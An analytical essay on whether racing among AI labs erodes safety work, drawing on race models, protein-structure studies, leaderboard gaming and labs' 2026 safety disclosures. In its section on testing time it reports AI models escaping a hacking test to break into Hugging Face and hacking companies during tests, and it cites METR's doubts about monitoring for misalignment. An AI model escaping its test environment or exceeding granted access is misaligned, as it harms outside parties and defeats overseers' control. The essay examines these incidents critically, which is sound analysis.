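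The speed-up also depends on the work that AI cannot do. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes this point with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/k).

If AI does half of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole only doubles in speed. If AI does 80% of the work at that rate, research becomes about 5 times faster, and at 95%, about 17 times faster.

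Faster research widens the capability gap between labs even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points. If both labs' research became five times faster, the same lag would be a gap of about 23 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the best models of November 2026. The lag in months would grow only if the follower took longer than the leader to make each advance.

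In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of everyone else. They write mainly about states. They think it more plausible that domination would require a large lead, such as being at level 30 when the rival is at level 15, and they give several reasons why such a lead is hard to get. People who favor racing often imagine instead a level of AI that would dominate anything even slightly weaker.

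Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because returns to computing power and data diminish and a follower can train its model on the leader's outputs. A state could also steal the leader's model. By common estimates, AI companies reach only the second or third of five levels of security, and only the fifth would stop the most determined operations by well-resourced states. A state that feared domination might also sabotage the leader's data centers or attack them with missiles.

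An intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one, might produce a large enough lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid development would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case nobody would hold the advantage. They grant that none of these arguments is conclusive, since better algorithms could keep a leader ahead and AI might improve security.

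They use a simple game to show how this changes the incentives. In the first version, a state gets 4 if only it races, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because a decisive lead is less likely. A state now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But if the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. With these payoffs alone, a state that saw any chance of its rival racing would therefore still do better to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the rival's choice isn't fixed. Racing makes the rival more likely to race, while agreements and deterrence can make that less likely.

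Their most relevant points for companies are that followers can copy and catch up. But a lab could gain a lasting advantage without dominating the world, if it sold enough to buy more computing power than its rivals, build better models and sell even more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. So far this process has not locked in a winner, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite OpenAI's early lead in sales.

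### What people expect to lose by coming second

Labs respond to the prize they expect, which may be larger than the real one. The best measurement of such a difference comes from biology. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists are "scooped" when another team publishes a structure first.

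Most scooped projects are hard to find because scientists abandon them. Structural biologists, however, have to upload their results to a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, before a journal will publish them, and the results stay secret until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams uploaded the same structure before any of them could see the others' results. The losing team had already finished its work, so comparing winners with losers mostly isolates the reward for being first. Winners might still have been better scientists, but the outcomes were hard to predict from the teams' records, and Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could observe.

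Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the papers that beat them. The winner got about 56% of the pair's citations and the loser 44%, which is far from winner-take-all. About 85% of scooped projects were still published. Most of the citation penalty arose because scooped papers appeared in less prestigious journals. Scientists who had been scooped also received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers lost more than veterans.

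Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect if a competitor published first.

| | Scientists' expectation | All projects in the data | Projects most like the survey's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

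The survey described a very promising project that lost to a paper in *Science*, so the last column is the fairer comparison. That comparison makes the scientists' overestimate of their chance of being scooped smaller, but it makes their view of the consequences look even more pessimistic. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

To see how much such pessimism might matter, suppose the two labs in the example divide a total reward of 8 and everything else stays as before.

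| How the winner and loser divide the reward | Prize spread | Capability spending |
|---|---|---|
| 56–44, as Hill and Stein measured | 1.0 | 55 |
| 62–38, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales | 1.9 | 60 |
| 71–29, as the scientists expected | 3.4 | 65 |
| 100–0 | 8 | 75 |

If the labs chose together, they would choose 50, so contestants with the scientists' beliefs would overinvest about three times as much as contestants who knew the real division. In the sales row, the whole difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is counted as an effect of rank, which probably exaggerates that effect.

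Two other findings may carry over to AI. First, the penalty for coming second grew with the delay. Papers released within a month of each other received equal citations, while those released eight months later lost about half. If customers and journalists behave similarly, a lab should lose little by being a few weeks behind. Second, when a little-known team beat a well-known one, the winner got only 46% of the citations, compared with 65% when the well-known team won. An established lab might therefore lose less by slipping to second than an obscure one would gain by taking the lead.

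Lab leaders are probably less mistaken about how losing first place affects sales than the scientists are about the effects of being scooped. Few scientists are scooped at this late stage, so they have little chance to learn how much it harms them. Labs often lose first place and can check their revenue afterward.

Labs can't use their experience of sales to correct their beliefs about a lasting advantage, because no lab has yet gained one. Even a small chance of such an advantage can outweigh current sales. With the 62–38 split, the spread is 1.9 and capability spending is 60. If each lab also believes there is a 1% chance that the winner will gain a lasting prize worth 100, the spread rises by 1 and capability spending rises to 63. If the labs put the chance at 5%, they spend 73, close to the 75 of the base case. Hill and Stein hope that better information will ease scientists' fears about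 coming second, but labs could learn from their own sales that second place pays well and still race because they fear that it will stop paying well.

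## Whether rewards for rank draw effort away from unranked work

A lab that fears coming second has a reason to do more of whatever improves its rank. Whether safety suffers depends on where the extra effort comes from. The lab might raise more money and hire more people, or it might take compute and staff from unranked work.

### When one task counts and another does not

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

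In the model, a school can measure test preparation but not other teaching. Teachers do some of both even on a fixed salary, because people enjoy work up to a point. A bonus for test scores leads them to do more test preparation, and each extra unit of it takes k units away from other teaching. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of test preparation is

B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of test preparation and B₂ is the value of one more unit of other teaching. If the teacher does mind risk and the scores are noisy, the best bonus is closer to zero.

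Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the two tasks don't affect each other, k is 0 and the school should pay a bonus equal to the full value of 1. If a unit of test preparation takes away half a unit of other teaching, the best bonus falls to 0.5. At k = 1, teachers can move their time freely between the tasks, and any bonus would move all of it to test preparation. A school that wants some of both should then pay a fixed salary, however accurate the tests are. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward finishing on time. The owner can easily measure a delay, but a builder with a bonus for speed would neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner can't measure.

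The result reverses if the tasks help each other. If each unit of test preparation adds half a unit of other teaching, k is −0.5 and the best bonus rises to 1.5, because rewarding the measured task also increases the unmeasured one.

Only some safety research also improves a model's performance. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots much more useful. Testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon does little to raise its benchmark scores. To see how a prize affects each kind of work, suppose safety work in the two-lab example has a useful part, which counts half as much as capability work toward a lab's performance, and a part that doesn't count at all. Each part is worth half as much to the lab as all safety work was before.

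| Prize for first place | Capability | Useful safety | Other safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 16 | 63 | 31 | 6 |

A bigger prize increases safety work that also improves performance and reduces other safety work. If no safety work improved performance, a prize of 8 would leave each kind with 12.5 units. When one kind does improve performance, total safety spending rises from 25 to 40, but spending on the other kind falls from 12.5 to 10 because the two now compete for the same budget. A lab could truthfully report that competition had increased its safety research even though it had cut its tests for rare disasters.

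These figures again assume a fixed budget. A lab can raise more money, but it can't as easily get more time before a release. If a safety test can't run alongside other work, a week of testing delays the release by a week, whatever the lab's budget.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides weaker rewards. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's time, or it can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, who then has no bonus to pursue. An AI lab can similarly create a safety team and judge its members on safety alone. This keeps the team focused on safety but doesn't protect its share of compute, since the executives who allocate compute still care about the lab's rank.

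### Rushed work in structural biology

The closest real-world evidence comes from structural biology, where scientists overestimated the harm of being scooped. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether competition to publish first lowers the quality of protein structures. A scientist can get a better structure by growing better crystals and refining the model for longer, but a rival may publish in the meantime. Promising projects attract the most rivals, so the theory predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

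The study covers 20,434 structures in the Protein Data Bank, each the first structure of its protein. Hill and Stein measured how promising a project was by predicting how often other scientists would cite it within three years. They used only facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explain about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so they are a rough guide.

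Quality is easier to measure in structural biology than in most sciences. One score reflects how fine the detail in the X-ray data is. Another shows how well the finished model fits data that the scientist set aside while building it, and a third counts unrealistic angles in the protein's backbone. These scores don't depend on how interesting the protein is, and scientists can't inflate them because the database calculates or checks all three itself.

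Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of promise with projects at the 10th. About 10% of the more promising projects ended up in a late-stage race, compared with 6% of the others. Scientists also finished the more promising projects faster and produced worse structures.

The quality gap does not seem to arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also found the gap when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it does not arise only because careless scientists choose popular topics.

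The most informative comparison is with structural genomics consortia, which aimed to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. They had less to gain from being first, and published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. If promising proteins are harder to solve, that difficulty should lower quality in both groups, so the difference between the groups should show the effect of competition.

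| Change from the least to the most promising projects | Other scientists | Consortia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to finished structure | 2 months less | 2 months more | 4 months less |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 lower |

A fall of 0.4 standard deviations would take an average structure to roughly the 34th percentile. Hill and Stein consider the estimate conservative because the consortia may have felt some competition too. For the least promising proteins, which gave researchers little reason to race, the two groups' structures were about equally good.

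Besides having different incentives, the consortia had larger teams than other scientists and worked on simpler proteins. They also finished over a year sooner on average, but mainly because they usually didn't write a paper, so their speed does not by itself mean poor work. The comparison is sound only if these differences matter equally for promising and unpromising proteins. Still, an earlier analysis supports the same conclusion. *Quality of protein crystal structures* (Brown and Ramaswamy, 2007) found that the consortia's structures were better on average and that general-science journals, which publish the most sought-after results, had a larger share of poor ones.

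A survey experiment avoids the problem of comparing different proteins. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on it, and others that almost certainly nobody else was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, but their score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower. The drop was 5% to 10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. In all, more than 8,000 scientists in ten fields took the survey, and the results were similar in most fields. In their answers, competition affected speed far more than care. They may have understated how much they would cut back on quality, though some of the saved time may come from working harder or dropping other projects.

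By redoing structures, later teams closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again, at about $120,000 per structure. The database contains 19,000 repeats if only clear improvements are counted, and 55,000 if every repeat is. The estimated cost of the repeats since 1971 is therefore $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, and other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The upper figures probably overstate the cost of racing, because scientists would have redone some structures anyway as their methods improved.

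The estimate leaves out the harm from waiting for better structures. The first improved structure appeared after 3.1 years on average, and the best one after 4.1 years. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug requires more detail. About 35% of the competing scientists' structures fell short of one common standard for drug design, and about 45% fell short of another.

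Structural biologists once limited these races themselves. A scientist who announced having grown crystals of a protein could usually count on others not to work on it. This custom protected the stage where patience matters most, after one team had shown that the project was feasible. Hill and Stein report that it became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. A similar custom among AI labs would let the first lab to reach a new capability test it without fear of losing its place, but rivals would have to give up a prize they could still win.

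Competition therefore lowered the quality of work that scientists had good reason to do carefully, even though the prize was moderate. Hill and Stein found that the winner of a race got about 56% of the two competitors' combined citations, although scientists expected a bigger gap. If labs respond the same way, they could start to work less carefully even without a winner-take-all market.

AI labs may have more reason to be careful than scientists who publish protein structures, because a lab whose model harms its customers loses business, while a slightly blurred structure does its author little harm. But neglect would be harder to see in AI, because every structure in the database has a quality score and nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe with anything like that accuracy. A poor structure wastes money and delays research until another team redoes it, but it harms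 few people. A later team can't undo an AI catastrophe, so a much smaller loss of care could matter more.

### Tuning models to win a ranking

Rewards for rank can also lead people to raise their measured performance without improving their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to state tests in 1989 to get a better performance rating, and AI labs have subtler ways to improve their measured results.

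*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. It combined data on two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some labs tested many versions of a model under anonymous labels, saw the scores privately and published only the best one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those in Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

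Choosing the best of several scores raises a lab's rating even if the versions tested are identical, because each score includes some luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 6 points. The best of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points above its true rating.

The size of this effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that these results depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said even this would disappear as new users voted. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, called the effect an order of magnitude smaller than claimed.

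For identical versions, the simple calculation above supports Arena's figure. But the leader in Arena's mid-November 2026 ranking was only seven points ahead, so an 11-point gain could decide first place until enough new votes arrive. A temporary lead may be enough for a lab that wants headlines on release day.

Real versions also differ from one another. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of one of their own models, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. They also entered two identical copies of a smaller model, which scored 1069 and 1052. Arena pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also argued that a good benchmark should help labs find their best version. That argument is fair if the version that wins the most votes is also the best for other purposes.

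An experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that training for a ranking may do little to improve a model's other work. They trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra Arena data did little for performance on other tasks, which makes this experiment the closest match to the teacher example among the evidence from AI rankings. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain might not appear in its ranking. But Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's.

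Access to this data was uneven. The researchers estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena replied that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many versions as Arena's systems allowed, and that large labs had more models to test. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its main product.

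Meta's Llama 4 is an example of such tuning. In early April 2025, its Maverick model rose to second place on Arena, and users were puzzled because it did not seem that good to them. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one people could use. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a custom model built to appeal to human voters (Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to change its rules.

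The current rules are in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. If a lab lists a model on Arena shortly before its release, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it differs. When a lab has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Both rules make the Llama 4 tactic harder, but labs may test several versions in private and withdraw any of them before release. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, but the rules include neither measure.

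The same problem can affect rankings based on fixed sets of questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many secret attempts would be enough to explain a model's lead. Similar versions of a model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so extra attempts help less than they would if the versions were unrelated. In their examples, 27 related versions distort the result as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would.

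The study applied the method to 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had made any secret attempts. Hidden selection could therefore change the conclusion for at most three pairs. The study does not estimate how many versions any lab tried, but it suggests that a lab can often move up a place through luck or a small adjustment, without building a noticeably better model.

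The leaderboard evidence shows that some labs care enough about rank to spend effort on the ranking itself, but it is weak evidence that they do less safety work as a result. Submitting 27 versions of a finished model takes few resources compared with training it. The people who tune a model to please voters might otherwise have worked on its coding skills, in which case the tuning takes effort away from real capability, not from safety. The tuning would harm safety work if it delayed safety tests or used staff and compute meant for them, and showing that would require records of what the labs spend on safety.

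## What frontier labs have spent on safety and what changed it

Few records of what frontier labs have spent on safety are public. The labs publish long reports on the safety tests of their major models but rarely say how much compute, staff or time the tests took. Most of their disclosures about safety spending date from 2026.

### Compute

Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026. Anthropic published this estimate in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates as July 13 to 20 and adds that research led by AI took about 12%. No other frontier lab seems to have published a comparable share. One week may not be typical, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work.

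Safety spending is large in dollars even though its share is small. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses Anthropic's accounts to estimate that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of its compute spending. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to research, safety research used about $400 million of compute in those three months.

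Whether 6% is too little depends on what a larger share would achieve. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Gan's model can be used to estimate the effect of a smaller increase. Its starting case is a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and is 18 months away from AI better than the top human experts. If the lab doubles safety's share to 10% by taking compute from capability research, Gan's formulas imply that it reaches that level about 18 days later and learns about safety roughly a fifth faster.

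These results assume that research speed rises with the square root of compute and that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute. If both assumptions are roughly right, doubling the safety budget causes a delay that is short by most standards. But the leading model on Epoch AI's index typically keeps first place for only about seven weeks, so an 18-day delay could still keep a lab from reaching first place.

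OpenAI has disclosed the compute cost of one safeguard, a system introduced in August 2026 to monitor its riskiest internal work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not pass this on to customers. The 20% applies only to that work, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on safety overall. If the system covers a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it adds 5% to the total, and if it covers a twentieth, it adds 1%.

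### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI far more capable than people. A new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike was to use it. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to people familiar with the team, it never received close to 20% and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

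Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would now cover only a small share of the company's compute, because it applied to the compute of 2023. If OpenAI's compute tripled each year, in line with its spending on compute, it had 27 times as much in July 2026 as when it made the promise, and 20% of the original amount would be 0.7% of the new total. A promise of a share of all future compute would have grown with the company, but it would have cost far more.

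### Staff

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese lab Z.ai returned the survey, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and it described that team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic listed four teams.

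Outsiders have tried to estimate how much labs invest in safety. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred, though Olson called the underlying estimate rough. Another analysis, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, uses an AI model to sort each lab's publications by title and tracks the share about safety. That share is a poor guide to staffing. Labs gain goodwill by publishing safety research and lose an advantage by publishing capability research, so their publications probably overstate how much of their work is on safety. Job postings might be better evidence because a lab has to describe the people it wants to hire. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings every day.

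Even the existence of a team can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that the team remains. Regularly published headcounts would settle most of that dispute.

### Time for testing

Competition should reduce testing time more than any other resource labs put into safety, since extra money can't always shorten a test. The best-known evidence comes from *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, an April 2025 Financial Times article for which Criddle interviewed people involved in testing OpenAI's models. They said that outside testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that some had less than a week with a new model, o3. They blamed competitive pressure. One person who had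 tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it was confident in its methods. Both accounts could be true. In Hill and Stein's survey, biologists facing a rival expected to finish much sooner but planned only slightly fewer quality checks. Automated tests can check for known dangers in hours. They are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to test for, which may take a tester weeks of trying things out.

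By mid-2026, the longest access that outside evaluators had to a model before release had grown again, but it was still far short of six months. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous period of such access, two chose the answer for two to three weeks. OpenAI reported that outside tests of its latest flagship ended only after it had made the model broadly available to its own staff. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests.

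Safety work timed to a public release now addresses only part of the danger, because models can cause harm while a lab is still testing them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that both labs acknowledged running those tests without safeguards they use on public models, presumably to measure the models' full abilities rather than to save money. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This would make labs spend time on safety during training as well as before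 release.

### Policies that depend on rivals

Labs' safety policies are the clearest written evidence that competition affects how careful the labs are. These policies list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a lab will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. In 2025 and 2026, several labs made their restraint depend on what other labs do.

OpenAI added such a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards for a dangerous capability if a rival releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a less protected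 system is available.

Polborn's model of dangerous technologies contains the same reasoning, though OpenAI's clause doesn't let the company lower its safeguards all the way to the rival's level. But the reasoning holds only for a danger that every lab shares, not for accidents that each lab can cause on its own. The clause's condition on overall risk addresses this problem only if OpenAI judges that risk correctly while under pressure to release.

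Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar exception in 2024, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same capability without equivalent ones. The policy's central promise was to pause whenever safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, replaced it with a promise to delay development if Anthropic both considered the risk of catastrophe significant and believed it had a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

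A lab that slows down only when it is well ahead behaves like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which is safer the larger its lead. At present, a lab would rarely stay well ahead for long, since OpenAI closed Anthropic's November 2026 lead on Epoch AI's index in about a week.

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some protections are worth much less to society if only one lab adopts them. Guarding a model against theft, for example, does little good if thieves can take an equally dangerous model from a competitor. The company therefore offered these protections as recommendations to the whole industry, and its own adoption could depend on whether others followed. It has since revised the framework, and told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented version 3.1.

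In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost." A month later, OpenAI announced another change to its policy, a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

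These clauses show that labs want the option to reduce their protections in response to rivals, but not that they have done so. They also don't show how much a lab spends, and a lab could use a rival's carelessness as an excuse for a saving it wanted anyway. A policy that depends on rivals can also strengthen protections. Anthropic's new policy promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, so Anthropic would have to improve its safeguards if a rival improved its own.

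### When labs accepted a cost

In August 2026, OpenAI unilaterally paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next. The pause lasted two weeks, while it strengthened its research systems and had people attack them to find weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. It paused training again in September after another escape.

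Competition had not eased that summer, so OpenAI's view of the danger is the most natural explanation. In the two-lab example, the breach would have raised b, the value of safety to the lab itself. Customers and governments were also watching, so visible safety measures had become more rewarding. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies, said in August that it did not need to slow down.

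OpenAI did not lose the top rank because of its first pause. It released Astra in early September, and by October it shared first place with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index. The competitive disadvantage from holding back the largest run might take longer to appear. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

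Moonshot, a Chinese lab, accepted a permanent loss of capability to limit misuse. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). On December 3, the model still ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

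A lab can therefore give up some dangerous ability and keep its rank, at least when the ranking gives little weight to the affected skill. Moonshot also gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi's predecessor, which had scored 33%, and still released a model that was far better at hacking. Filtering data is particularly useful for a lab that publishes its model's weights, because the lab can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people run. But this case is only weak evidence about safety work that delays a release or takes compute from capability research, because such work would affect every score at once.

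### What insiders and reviewers report

Two employees who resigned from frontier labs in the fall of 2026 strongly criticized the labs. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing toward AI that could improve itself and of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But he also believed that Anthropic was trying its best, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital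 Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

People who give up a job at a leading lab to make such a charge are more credible than a competitor would be. But employees who are satisfied with their lab's precautions rarely make news by staying, and neither resignation came with figures on spending. The resignations are better evidence that people close to the work consider the precautions inadequate than that rivalry is the cause, though Coxon did blame the race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees still at the labs also cited "intense competitive pressure" in a petition for a joint slowdown. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

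The evaluator METR had better access and examined a narrower question, Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

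Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, describes its safety culture in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) as relatively strong but still inadequate. METR's findings fit that description. They also suggest that models' limited capability currently contains some risks that safety spending would otherwise have to address, and that this will end as models improve.

### Rivalry, cost or belief

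A low safety budget could have at least three causes. The lab may fear that spending more on safety would make it fall behind its rivals. Even without rivals, it may find safety work too expensive because customers would pay well for the same compute. Or it may believe that present risks are low and that more safety work would achieve little.

Each row below changes one number in the two-lab example's base case until safety's share falls from 25% to Anthropic's 6%.

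| Cause | Change to the base case | Capability and safety, choosing separately | Capability and safety, choosing together | Overinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | The prize is 59 instead of 8 | 94 and 6 | 50 and 50 | 44 |
| Cost | Capability apart from rank is worth 13.7 times as much | 94 and 6 | 93 and 7 | 1 |
| Belief | The lab values safety about a fifth as much | 94 and 6 | 84 and 16 | 10 |

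The same 6% can mean that the contest distorts the budget enormously or hardly at all. If cost is the cause, an agreement between the labs would barely change their spending, and only people outside the labs would have a reason to demand more. If belief is the cause, it also matters whether the belief is correct, because labs that underestimate the danger would spend too little even if they decided together.

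There is some evidence for each cause. The clauses about rivals support the first, as does Anthropic's statement that it would expect its compute figures to shift if labs coordinated on the pace of development. A company filing quoted by Gan supports cost as a cause. In it, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool and says demand for it has historically exceeded supply. A chip running a safety experiment therefore can't serve a customer. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach supports belief as a cause, because new information about the danger changed the company's behavior within weeks.

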